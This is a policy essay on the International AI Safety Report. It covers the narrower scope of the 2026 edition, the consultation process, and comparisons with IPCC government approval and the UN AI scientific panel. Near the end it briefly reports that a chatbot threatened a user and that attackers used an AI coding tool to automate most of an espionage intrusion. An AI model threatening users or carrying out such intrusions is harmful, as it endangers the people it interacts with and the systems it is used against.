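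Formally, the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, decides the scope on the panel's advice, and in the interim report he credited the panel with helping to shape the scope. But the governments at Bletchley had already set its outer limits when Britain commissioned him.

### A limit on systems, not on harms

In the founding statement of November 2023, the UK government gave the Report a "narrowly defined scope", namely the risks and capabilities of frontier models. The government wanted the Report to complement work by the UN, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that researches AI.

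The 2024 rules limit the Report by type of AI system. Under a general principle the UK government applied to all reports, each should aim to be "comprehensive of capabilities and risks" for the systems in scope. The rules therefore exclude a program that only screens job applicants, but if they include chatbots, the Report should aim to cover every serious way chatbots cause harm.

Bengio kept to this in the first two reports, which cover the same 13 risks, from scams to copyright infringement. In the interim report, he said he had excluded narrow AI, which performs one specific task, partly for lack of time. In the January 2025 edition, he no longer mentioned time but still excluded narrow AI, saying that general-purpose AI had advanced fastest and researchers had studied its risks less.

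The 2026 edition covers the same type of AI but leaves out some of its risks, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of comprehensiveness. Bengio's authority over scope doesn't clearly settle the matter, because the published rule granting it, unlike the principle, applies only to the first report.

### What the 2026 edition dropped

The tables of contents of the two full editions show how the chapter on risks changed. The page counts below are approximate because they are based on the page where each section starts.

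| Type of risk | Sections in January 2025 | Pages | Sections in February 2026 | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | 26 | The same four subjects | 26 |
| Malfunctions | Reliability, bias, loss of control | 22 | Reliability, loss of control | 13 |
| Systemic risks | Labour market, AI research divide, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | 39 | Labour market, human autonomy | 12 |

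The later edition omits six sections that had filled 38 of these 87 pages. Malicious use kept all its sections, so its share of pages rose from 30% to 51%. Shares are a better comparison than page counts because the two editions have different page layouts.

In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues give bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of subjects they no longer address. They don't mention the international AI divide or market concentration, though both also lost their sections.

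The 2026 edition still covers part of the divide, through figures on adoption. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while the rate is probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In the January 2025 section, which was about who can build AI, Bengio reported that research was concentrated in a few Western countries and China, largely because computing power is so expensive, and that this could make much of the world more dependent on them. Adoption figures don't measure that dependence, because a country can have millions of users and still rely on foreign companies for every model they use.

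The January 2025 edition warned about market concentration: if banks and hospitals all relied on the same few systems, a single bug could disrupt them all at once. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote in his 2026 foreword that the new edition reviews "concentration of power" among AI's wider impacts, but it has no section on that subject. He may have been thinking of passing remarks or an earlier outline.

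The interim report had at most two pages on the environment, after which Bengio promised more. The January 2025 report had 11 pages on it, the longest section on any risk, but the report a year later had none.

The 2026 edition is also broader in some respects. A new section on human autonomy covers evidence that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and that some users of "companion" apps become lonelier. The chapter called "Technical approaches to risk management" in the January 2025 edition no longer has "technical" in its title, and it now includes a section on making society more resilient.

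### The reasons the editors gave

Bengio attributes the narrower scope to "extensive consultation". He and his colleagues now concentrate on "emerging risks", which they define as risks "that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". They argue that a rigorous review is most useful where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower edition complements the UN scientific panel, which has a wider remit. They also cite the Bletchley Declaration, which singled out frontier risks such as misuse and loss of control, though they acknowledge that it also recognised human rights, fairness and privacy.

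Uncertainty doesn't explain the choice of subjects well. In January 2025, Bengio listed harms that were already well established, including scams, non-consensual intimate imagery, biased outputs, unreliable answers and privacy violations. The 2026 edition dropped bias and privacy from this list but kept the other three.

The definition of emerging risks works better, but not perfectly. It fits the removal of bias, which affects old and simple systems as well as the newest ones. It doesn't fit the removal of environmental effects, because training the most advanced models takes rapidly growing amounts of computing power, and so more energy and water. And companion apps can make people lonely without using a frontier model.

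The UN panel is a reasonable argument for narrowing the scope, since two reports with the same contents would waste the time of the few scientists qualified to write them. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 to assess AI's opportunities as well as its risks. Diplomats had a draft resolution by March, so the 2026 edition's planners could anticipate the panel.

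Still, dividing the work with the UN would not obviously have led to this selection of topics. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* that a single UN working group cover AI's effects on jobs, the climate and privacy. The Report dropped the climate and privacy but kept jobs. The UN panel also published nothing until July 2026, so a minister who wanted an international assessment of AI bias in spring 2026 had to go back to the Report's January 2025 edition.

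### Who was consulted

Bengio doesn't say whom he consulted about the scope, and there is no known list of participants or summary of their requests. The planning phase ran from February to July 2025. The "ongoing stakeholder consultations" that the UK government mentioned in January 2025 were about who would host and chair the Report in future.

On the public record, only Ireland's panel member and Bengio, in the interim report, expressed wishes about the scope, and both wanted a broader one. Somebody must have argued successfully for a narrower scope, or Bengio changed his mind.

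Dobbe (2025) criticised the same lack of explanation a week after the January 2025 edition came out. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response from Delft University of Technology, he objected that the edition didn't discuss how complete its list of risks was or explain how anyone had "determine[d] and negotiate[d]" what to include. Dobbe later became one of the 71 informal reviewers of the 2026 edition. That edition is an improvement because it states that its scope is narrower and gives examples of what was removed. With very little effort, it could also have included a page on who was consulted and what they wanted, which would have answered the rest of his complaint.

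### The priorities of governments

The rival explanation is that the Report followed a change in powerful governments' priorities. In February 2025 Britain changed the name of the AI Safety Institute, which houses most of the Secretariat, to the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The United States had changed course a few weeks earlier. Dobbe described President Trump's first executive orders as an attack on the regulatory structures that might have supported AI safety norms.

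| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Pouget and colleagues propose a narrow annual report on advanced AI alongside a broad UN one |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office |
| 29 January 2025 | The first full edition appears and describes the scope of any future reports as "not yet decided" |
| February 2025 | Planning of the second edition begins, and Britain renames its institute |
| March 2025 | Diplomats receive a draft resolution on the UN scientific panel |
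| July 2025 | Planning ends, and the White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly creates the UN panel |
| 3 February 2026 | The second full edition appears with a narrower scope |

These dates show that government influence was possible. Planning began in the same month that the host institute changed its name, and the institute's staff were advising the Chair. If Bengio had announced the narrower scope in the autumn of 2024, it would have been too early for the new British and American policies to have caused it. But the dates don't show that anyone asked for the change, and the UN negotiations, which took place during the same months, fit the timeline just as well.

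The choice of subjects is a slightly better test. The British explanation fits the removal of bias as a subject and the larger share given to weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It doesn't explain why the writers kept the labour market or added human autonomy, since neither is a security matter.

The American explanation also only partly fits the evidence. The White House's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the US government's framework for managing AI risks. The Report did drop bias and the environment, but its section on manipulation, the closest subject to misinformation, grew from five pages to seven even though the chapter became much shorter. The narrower scope also failed to keep the United States' support, if that was its purpose.

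The idea of a narrow report also predates both changes of policy. In an August 2024 paper, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single report could satisfy everyone. A narrow one might frustrate the many countries, including China and France, that worry more about missing out on AI. A broad one would be slower and give governments more to disagree about, and Britain and the United States might fear that it diluted the discussion of risk. They therefore proposed separate reports. Two of the paper's authors also wrote for the 2026 edition.

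The change can therefore be explained without the politics of 2025. But governments may still have influenced it, because Britain had asked for a narrow scope at Bletchley and, according to the paper, had reasons to keep preferring one. Most likely, Bengio and his planners wanted a shorter, more specialised report for their own reasons, and by 2025 the governments best placed to object did not want to. This is a guess, and records of the planning phase could prove it wrong.

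### Too narrow or too broad

Dobbe would have widened the scope. He works in system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators. On this view, tests of a model alone cannot establish that it is safe. A chatbot that answers medical questions accurately may still be dangerous in a clinic where nobody has time to check it. Dobbe also wanted discussions of AI safety to take account of ecological damage, inequality and threats to democracy. The broader chapter on risk management partly addresses his first point, but the loss of the environment section goes against the second.

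Published complaints that the January 2025 scope was too broad are harder to find. The closest is a more general argument in Tech Policy Press that AI safety is so broad that people talk past one another, and that specialised groups should work on narrower themes alongside the broad discussions.

The case for narrowing is reasonably strong if someone else covers what the Report drops. A team of about 30 writers can't keep up with every effect of AI each year, and copyright and pathogens require different expertise. But narrowing hurts some countries more than others. Countries with large AI companies lost little when the Report dropped its sections on the research divide and market concentration, but those subjects may matter more to Kenya or Rwanda than the details of loss of control.

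### Subjects missing from every edition

Some of the most politically awkward subjects have never had a section in the Report. In the first two reports, Bengio placed military uses of narrow AI, such as autonomous weapons, outside the scope because other forums deal with them. That reason doesn't explain why no edition has a section on military uses of general-purpose AI, the type of system the Report covers.

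State surveillance has no section either. The January 2025 edition's privacy section would have been the natural place for it, but that section's summary covered leaks of personal data and malicious actors who infer sensitive facts about individuals. The 2026 edition has no privacy section.

Each edition gives the benefits of AI a few sentences. In January 2025, Bengio called them "vast" but beyond the report's scope. This brief treatment is some evidence against government control, because ministers like to talk about benefits, as the forewords show, and many would presumably have welcomed a chapter on them. The evidence is weak, though, because the Bletchley governments had themselves asked for a report on capabilities and risks.

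The Report does describe governments as a source of danger. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that state-associated attackers are actively using general-purpose AI in their operations. But every government can read a passage about state-backed hackers as describing another country's hackers. A chapter on how governments use AI to watch their own citizens would be much harder to read that way.

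## Comparison with the climate panel and the UN panel on AI

Britain named the IPCC as an inspiration for the 2024 rules but left out its best-known feature, the meeting at which governments approve the summary of a climate report line by line. That meeting gives governments far more control over the text than they have over the Report, but it also makes it awkward for them to dispute sentences they have approved. Members of the UN scientific panel on AI, by contrast, need no UN approval for their findings.

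### How governments approve a climate report

The IPCC's members are countries, and its reports assess published research on climate change. A full assessment has three volumes, on the physical science, the impacts of warming and ways to limit it, plus a synthesis report. Each comes with a Summary for Policymakers, the part ministers are most likely to read. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2018), a volume goes through five stages.

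1. A scoping meeting drafts an outline. Governments then decide whether they want the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. An elected bureau makes the selection and may add experts whom nobody nominated.
3. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments receive a copy for information.
4. Governments and experts review a second draft for at least eight weeks. Each government sends a single set of comments.
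5. Governments comment once more on the summary in writing, then meet the authors and approve it line by line. They accept the chapters as a whole.

Governments accept the chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced without negotiating the wording. The cover must state that they did not approve the volume "in detail".

Governments have the most influence over an IPCC assessment at the beginning and the end. De Pryck reports in *Governmental Approval*, a chapter based partly on her observation of IPCC meetings from 2014 to 2022, that governments argue over the wording of the outline, even though it contains little more than chapter titles and a few indicative points. Oil-producing countries, for example, have opposed the term "fossil fuel" to draw attention away from the main causes of warming. Governments also approved the outlines for the next assessment without settling its timetable,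 so the findings may arrive too late for the stocktake that the Paris Agreement requires, according to *Delays and Disagreements*, a post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Bengio has more freedom at the outline stage because he decides the Report's scope within the limits set at Bletchley, and no government votes on his outline.

The approval meeting usually lasts a week. The authors sit on a podium, and delegates go through the draft with every change marked. If only a few delegations object to a sentence, they may work it out with the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room. If many object, the chair sets up a contact group led by two delegates, one from a developed and one from a developing country. If that fails, the summary can record the disagreement, or governments can agree to delete the sentence. De Pryck reports that governments dislike being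 named in the summary and usually ask for their reservations to go into the minutes. If officials feel the same way about the Report, that would help explain why only one panel member is known to have asked for a dissent note.

Under the IPCC's written procedures, a summary has to be consistent with the chapters, but the lead authors only "should be consulted" about whether it is. Their veto over changes is a matter of custom, though many descriptions make it sound more definite. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, writes that scientists can veto any edit that doesn't reflect the scientific consensus. According to De Pryck, changing a statement without the authors' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism, yet authors are also under strong pressure to compromise. She recounts how governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice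 from the 2014 synthesis. After the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became more cooperative, and the two sides reached agreement the next day. Bengio's best protection against governments is a similar threat to resign.

The consistency requirement can also work against the authors, who may have to change the chapters to match a summary that governments have approved. They must list any such changes in writing.

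The IPCC is much more open than the Report about its review process. Once a volume is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments from experts and governments, and the authors' responses. The most recent assessment drew almost 200,000 comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions*, a study of what politicians know about the IPCC's findings. The Report's Secretariat deals with far fewer reviewers, so workload would be a weak reason for not doing the same.

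### What approval does to a text

The best measurements of how summaries change during government approval come from *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016). For all eight summaries from the 2007 and 2013–14 assessments, it compares the draft that governments received with the version they approved. Every summary grew by between 17% and 53%. In the 2013–14 round, the average length rose from 8,309 words to 10,518.

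For the 2014 summary on impacts, they also classified all 886 changes by purpose. The authors made 598 of them before the meeting, while answering governments' written comments, and the other 288 came during the meeting. The earlier changes mostly concerned clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. Relevance to policy rose from 6% of the purposes before the meeting to 15% during it, while clarity fell from 20% to 13%.

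So two-thirds of the changes came at a stage that resembles the Report's own review, in which nominees send comments and the writers revise. Without an approval meeting, governments therefore still have most of their opportunities to affect a text. The comparison isn't exact, because IPCC authors revise knowing that the same governments must approve the result, so they have more reason to yield than Bengio's writers do.

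Mach and colleagues also looked at politically sensitive passages. Most got longer, but a few shrank or vanished.

| Passage | Words in the draft | Words in the final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent pause in warming (science, 2013) | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Cumulative emissions (science, 2013) | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| Global economic impacts (impacts, 2014) | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| Box on the climate treaty's objective (impacts, 2014) | 445 | 593 | +33% |
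| International cooperation (mitigation, 2014) | 677 | 233 | −66% |
| Box on the climate treaty's objective (synthesis, 2014) | 156 | 0 | −100% |

Governments can oppose a finding and still fail to keep it out of an IPCC summary, as happened with the passage on cumulative emissions. The passage concerned the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that the world can emit before warming passes a given level. *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea entered the IPCC's work, reports that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to it. The passage was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. But the IPCC authors had heard about the opposition in advance and prepared for it, and the passage almost doubled in length.

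The 2014 summary on mitigation fared worse, losing three figures and ten panels of other figures that showed emissions by region or by countries' income. Readers could infer from such graphs which countries should cut emissions most, and governments were then preparing to negotiate the Paris Agreement. Citing the economist Robert Stavins, De Pryck describes a second conflict over a paragraph on how well an earlier climate treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, had worked. Authors complained afterwards that the summary for policymakers had become a summary by policymakers. Only the summary lost material, because governments don't approve the chapters line by line. Several researchers have therefore proposed giving the chapters more prominence.

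Word counts don't show why a passage grew. Delegates may have added a useful example or buried the finding in qualifications, and De Pryck notes that researchers suspect governments of the latter. Mach and colleagues also relied on their own familiarity with the text to classify the purposes of the changes, and one of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the group that produced it. Their raw figures are still more informative than the anecdotes that dominated the debate before, and not all of them are favorable to the IPCC. Governments deleted 33 words for every 100 they and the authors added to the mitigation summary, and 47 for every 100 in the 2007 summary on impacts. In the other six summaries, they deleted between 7 and 17.

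Omissions are harder to count because a sentence that was never included leaves no text to compare. During the approval of the 2023 synthesis, Finland tried to have the summary name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia successfully objected, according to a journalist quoted in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. The authors had often taken the draft's wording verbatim from earlier reports, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) explains, but the delegates still had to agree on which messages mattered most.

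Line-by-line approval is also weaker evidence of agreement on each line than it may seem. In *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making*, an ethnographic study of the 2014 synthesis, De Pryck (2021) concluded that governments and authors reach consensus on the document as a whole rather than on individual statements, since both want to see their perspectives reflected. A delegate may therefore accept a sentence because she won an argument about another one, so quoting that sentence as the considered view of every government overstates the agreement.

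### Why scientists put up with it

Field called approval "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* He argued that it lets scientists test their explanations on the people who need them and lets governments help shape the message. The stronger defence is that approval makes governments joint owners of the findings. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN climate summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the latest report because they had approved it. De Pryck writes that people generally expect governments not to question an approved summary in other international forums, above all in the climate negotiations.

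This is an expectation, not a legal duty, and governments have defied it. In 2018 the United States joined in approving a summary on 1.5°C of warming, then had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At that year's climate conference it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report. Eight years later it declined to put its name to an AI report whose wording it had never had to approve. A government can evidently withhold its endorsement under either procedure, but in 2018 the United States had to withhold it from a text that its own delegates had gone through line by line.

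### The UN scientific panel

The General Assembly adopted the resolution that created the UN scientific panel by consensus, but reaching agreement required vague wording. Oweke gives the fullest account of the negotiations in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He took part in them on behalf of a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed that the panel needed protection from big technology companies.

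Many of those richer countries have nominees on the Report's advisory panel, so they can't object to every form of government involvement. Oweke doesn't explain their motives. Perhaps they saw less danger in advisers whom a Chair can ignore. They may also have worried that developing countries, which form a large majority in the General Assembly, would control any channel for government influence there.

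The UN chose the members of its AI panel very differently from how the Report's advisers are chosen. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, anyone could apply during a five-week call in autumn 2025, and over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries did. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, considering expertise, region, gender and nominations from member states, and the General Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026. No country may have more than two members. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might create a conflict. These are the two safeguards most clearly missing from the Report's arrangements for its own advisers.

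The resolution contains no rules of procedure for the UN panel, whereas in the IPCC governments decide those rules together. Oweke writes that the UN panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to draw up and apply the rules without guidance from governments. He considers this a lot to ask of 40 people who mostly meet online and know little about how the UN works. The lack of rules also leaves the panel free to design its own reviews and choose how to handle disagreements.

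At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize and co-founded the news site Rappler. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* less than four months later. On the report's web page, the panel's central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The findings cover seven areas, including the economy, the environment, human rights and democracy, and child safety. The next annual report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027.

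The UN panel has taken up some of the subjects that Bengio dropped from the Report in 2026, such as the environment. But the panel's mandate covers only non-military AI, and the Report has never had a section on military uses of general-purpose AI. Neither assessment therefore examines military uses, a subject on which governments are especially reluctant to take outside advice.

### Doubts about the UN panel's independence

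In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published a week after the preliminary report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown how it was independent (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They stressed that they had no evidence of capture, but objected that readers had to take the panel's independence on trust.

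They asked, among other things, whether governments filter the text, as they do in the IPCC. The United Nations had already answered part of this, stating that the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval" and that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work. That web page statement isn't a rule of procedure, however, and it doesn't cover informal pressure from the governments that appoint the members or pay for their work. Tucker and colleagues note that Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for the report, which lists no amounts or conditions. They also found no published declarations of members' interests. Such declarations matter because, by Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

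Another criticism, from Tucker and colleagues, is that the panel's report presents general agreement and adds only that "no member endorses every point", although the panel's task includes recording where scientists disagree. If they are right, a report can understate disagreement even when no government has approved its text. Forty scientists with four months to write will also tend to settle on wording that none of them objects to. Apparent consensus in the International AI Safety Report is therefore weak evidence that governments interfered with it.

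They also questioned the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which they say matches the research interests of some of the most prominent members. They objected to the lack of a published method for choosing and ranking topics. Dobbe had made a similar complaint about the Report in 2025.

Their remedies include published meeting summaries, replies to expert feedback, a conflict-of-interest committee and pooled funding that no single government can tie to a particular output. Most of these would suit the Report equally well. The paper discloses that Dignum, one of its authors, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. If anything, that gives her a reason to want the panel to succeed.

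### Bengio's two posts

Since March 2026 Bengio has led or co-led both international assessments of AI. Under the 2024 rules he decides every disputed sentence in the Report. On the UN panel he shares the chair with Ressa and answers to the 39 colleagues who, with him, elected the chairs, but the post lets him help write the panel's rules.

The double role has practical advantages, since few scientists have run an assessment of this kind and someone who sits on both bodies can keep them from duplicating work. The main disadvantage is that readers may treat the two reports as independent confirmation of each other. If both reports concluded that safeguards were falling behind, the second would add much less evidence than the same conclusion from an unconnected group, because one scientist helps to lead both groups and they draw on the same research. Both texts also contain a version of the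 evidence dilemma.

Ressa's presence is a partial remedy, because her expertise is in journalism and the integrity of information. She does not add a less worried view of AI, though. When the preliminary report came out, Xinhua quoted her as warning that the risks were too high and that the forces driving AI forward would not deliver its benefits. In the same press release, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged leaders to act "without delay". His call is a political statement attached to a scientific report, much like the ministers' forewords to the Report.

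Like Bengio, Amandeep Gill links the two projects. He holds the UN's seat on the Report's advisory panel and coordinates the secretariat of the UN panel, so he can comment on the Report's drafts while his staff support the UN's assessment. This makes it easier to share information, but it means that both bodies rely on some of the same people to keep them independent.

### Designs that nobody has adopted

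While diplomats were still negotiating the UN resolution, Morse and colleagues worked out voting rules for the Oxford Martin design, in which experts write the annual report and a separate council reviews it. The 15 to 20 experts would have no direct ties to governments or industry, and the General Assembly would elect 40 states to the council for three-year terms. The experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council (27 states if all 40 voted) backed a specific amendment. A state that lost the vote could still add a footnote, similar to a reservation to a treaty.

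Under this rule, the governments that disliked the 2014 figures on emissions by income group would have needed 27 votes to remove them, so a single delegation could not have succeeded by holding out until the others gave in. The plan would also be faster, one of the reasons Morse and colleagues gave for departing from consensus.

The weak point is the final vote. The council would also have to approve the report as a whole, again by two-thirds, so 14 states could block it. They could use that power to pressure the experts into changing a passage themselves, without winning a vote on an amendment. Finding 13 allies is harder than objecting alone, but developing countries already negotiate on AI as a bloc and would probably hold more than 14 seats. A deadline after which the experts could publish without approval would solve the problem, but it would make approval less meaningful.

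The General Assembly did not create such a council. It also ignored a suggestion that the UK AI Security Institute help run the working group on risks, which might have led the two reports to merge.

Bommasani, a contributor to the Report's January 2025 edition, would leave governments out altogether. In his view the Report is the best available synthesis of evidence on AI policy and should remain one, but nobody has a proper process for forming a consensus among scientists. He wants NeurIPS, the largest annual conference of AI researchers, to take this on with a permanent working group, public debates, and surveys of researchers before and after the conference. The surveys are the most attractive part. They could show that, say, 70% of respondents accept a claim, which no committee's careful sentence can do. He admits that the conference's close ties to the AI industry are a problem, and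 a government would find the results easy to ignore. (Bengio sits on the advisory board of NeurIPS as well.)

Pouget and colleagues proposed a pair of complementary reports in 2024, and only part of their proposal has come about. The subjects are divided roughly as they hoped, and the UN panel has the breadth they wanted, but governments have no role in drafting or approving its text. There are now two scientific assessments of AI, but governments have not agreed to the text of either one line by line.

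### Control and commitment

The table compares the three bodies on the four senses of independence. The last row covers governments' obligations regarding the text after publication.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the people? | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau selects them | Britain picked the Chair, who picks the writers; each participating government picks one adviser | The Secretary-General chose 40 names from an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them |
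| Who sets the scope? | Governments approve the outline | The Bletchley governments set the limits, and the Chair decides within them | The General Assembly set a broad, non-military mandate |
| Who decides the words? | Authors write the chapters; governments and authors agree the summary line by line | The Chair, after comments from the panel and others | The panel's members |
| Who can block publication? | Governments must accept the report, and one of them can hold up a line of the summary | No government has a formal right to | No government has a known right to |
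| What are governments bound to afterwards? | No legal duty, but a strong expectation that they won't dispute what they approved | Nothing | Nothing, though they discuss the findings at a UN meeting |

Governments have more control over the IPCC than over the Report in every row except the first, where the comparison is mixed. They also commit themselves more to the IPCC's findings. A negotiator who rejects an approved climate finding has to explain why her own government accepted it, while one who rejects a finding in the Report only has to say that her country's nominee gave technical feedback. Bommasani wrote that the January 2025 edition had "the endorsement of 30 nations", but those governments had made no such commitment.

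How much the Report loses without a commitment from governments to its findings depends on how they could use one. Climate findings feed into negotiations under a treaty, and negotiators save a great deal of time if nobody reopens the science there. AI has no comparable treaty. The UN meeting that receives the scientific panel's reports is, in the UN's words, "not a regulatory or enforcement body". Governments that committed to a set of findings about AI would therefore have few places to use them.

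The drawbacks of approval, on the other hand, would be immediate. The IPCC's experience suggests that governments would first weaken or remove passages that single out groups of countries or affect an ongoing negotiation. In the Report, those might be the passages on state-backed hackers or open-weight models. Delay is a smaller concern, because an approval meeting takes only a week and most of the six or seven years of an IPCC cycle is spent on other things. But AI research advances even in the weeks between the meeting and the launch. Bengio could add his note on OpenAI's o3 after the writing had ended because he didn't need anyone's permission.

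For now, the Report's independence matters more than the authority it would gain from line-by-line government approval. That could change if governments began to negotiate binding limits on AI, because they would then want a set of facts that no party could reopen. They could draw up a short list of findings and approve it line by line, while leaving the Report to the Chair. Governments removed figures from the climate panel's summary in 2014, which is a good reason to keep the two documents separate.

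## Whether the text reports consensus or what every government accepts

Governments have no vote on the Report's text, but it could still end up containing only what they accept if the writers left out claims they expected governments to oppose. In the conclusion to the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report "a high degree of convergence" among contributors on core findings: capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated, the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and techniques for managing risks are improving but insufficient. How much weight a minister should give to that convergence depends on whether it reflects the contributors' own judgment or what they expected governments to accept.

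### When agreement is evidence of knowledge

Scientists may agree because the evidence has convinced them, or because they share a bias or a common opponent. In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argued that outsiders should trust an agreement when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He named three conditions that make knowledge the likely explanation. The evidence should come from varied methods, which are unlikely to all go wrong in the same way. The people who agree should share standards, so that they mean the same thing by "strong evidence". They should also be socially diverse, which makes a common interest or prejudice a less plausible explanation.

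The finding on capabilities rests on varied evidence. Bengio and colleagues draw on exams, timed programming tasks and competitions, including one in which an AI system found 77% of the security flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. The evidence on risks is thinner. Much of what they know about AI in cyberattacks comes from the threat reports of AI companies. On biological weapons, a recent study by Anthropic, an American company that sells AI systems, found that AI gave substantial help with harmless stand-in tasks. Earlier studies had found little or no effect.

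In the interim report, Bengio listed criteria for a good source, such as describing its methods clearly and discussing objections in good faith. Those criteria help writers choose papers, but they don't explain how to turn the papers into an estimate of risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on how to do that. One co-author, Malcolm Murray, was a chapter lead for the 2026 edition of the report. The paper explains that nuclear engineers can specify in advance how a reactor might fail, while general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings where nobody can list every failure. Without a shared method, two contributors could both call a risk "potentially serious" when one means a one-in-ten chance and the other means one in ten thousand.

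The panel matters most for diversity. Judging by listed employers, apparently only one of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition works for an organisation based outside Europe and North America, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing. Four of the 24 senior advisers work at universities in Brazil, Chile and China. The rest of the geographical range comes mainly from the nominees. This is awkward for the Report because the nominees, who make its agreement more convincing on Miller's account, are also the people through whom governments could filter it.

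A group of scientists can have authority without being unanimous. In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), John Beatty and Alfred Moore argued that demanding unanimity is harmful because it gives members a reason to hide their doubts. They preferred "deliberative acceptance", in which members let a conclusion stand as the group's position because they think the group deliberated well, even if some of them don't believe the conclusion. A conclusion is more credible when the majority had to take a minority's arguments seriously, provided the group reports the disagreement accurately.

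The Report partly fits this model. In the first two reports, the contributors stated that they "continue to disagree" on several questions. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues specified that they differ on how quickly capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether safeguards will be adequate. The contributors therefore agree mostly about what has already happened and disagree about what comes next, as one would expect from people following the evidence.

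The International AI Safety Report does not show who disagrees, or how many. The section on loss of control cites published work on both sides, but the minority among the contributors could be two people or twenty. The only named dissenter is the Irish panel member who dissented in 2024. Readers would learn much more from a short anonymous poll of writers, advisers and nominees on a dozen main findings than from the phrase "high degree of convergence".

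### What government filtering would look like

Even a small chance of objection removes a lot of text if every government has a veto. Suppose a sentence is mildly awkward, and each of the 29 countries on the 2026 list has a 5% chance of objecting to it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody objects is

0.95²⁹ ≈ 0.23.

Fewer than a quarter of such sentences would survive. In practice more would, because governments often object to the same things. The panel also has no veto. But the calculation shows how much a text would lose if it kept only what every government accepts. The report is 220 pages long and full of specific claims about weapons, hackers and jobs, so it doesn't look like such a text.

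Weaker filtering is still possible, and it would leave three kinds of traces. The text would omit facts that embarrass a member. It would be vague where the evidence is firm, because nobody has a reason to object to a vague sentence. Its wording would become softer after officials read it. Each of these can also have an innocent cause, so a trace is evidence of filtering only if it would be less likely without filtering.

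### Hackers without a country

Anthropic's *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (November 2025) attributed a hacking campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. China has a nominee on the panel. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that "one AI developer" reported that "a threat actor" had automated 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical points. They do not name China or Anthropic.

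A filter that protected China would produce this omission. The writers might have had a scientific reason for it, since Anthropic didn't publish the technical traces that would let outsiders check who was responsible. But outsiders couldn't check the 80–90% figure either, and the writers repeated it as the company's claim. They could have done the same with the attribution.

House style is a better explanation. The writers often leave out names, for example when they describe threats that "one leading general-purpose AI chatbot" made against a user. They also leave out countries that have no seat on the panel. Their table of persuasion experiments includes *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein et al., 2024), which used real covert propaganda for comparison. The propaganda articles probably originated in Iran or Russia, but the table names neither country, even though neither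 has a nominee who could have objected. The writers also mention export controls on advanced chips as a possible barrier to the spread of AI without naming the United States, the best-known source of such controls.

The writers seem generally reluctant to name states, and there is no sign that they gave China special favour. Their reluctance could be diplomatic, because naming Iran and Russia but leaving out China would have looked very bad. They do, however, write that there is "strong evidence" that state-sponsored attackers use AI in their operations, which the interim report's section on cyberattacks did not say.

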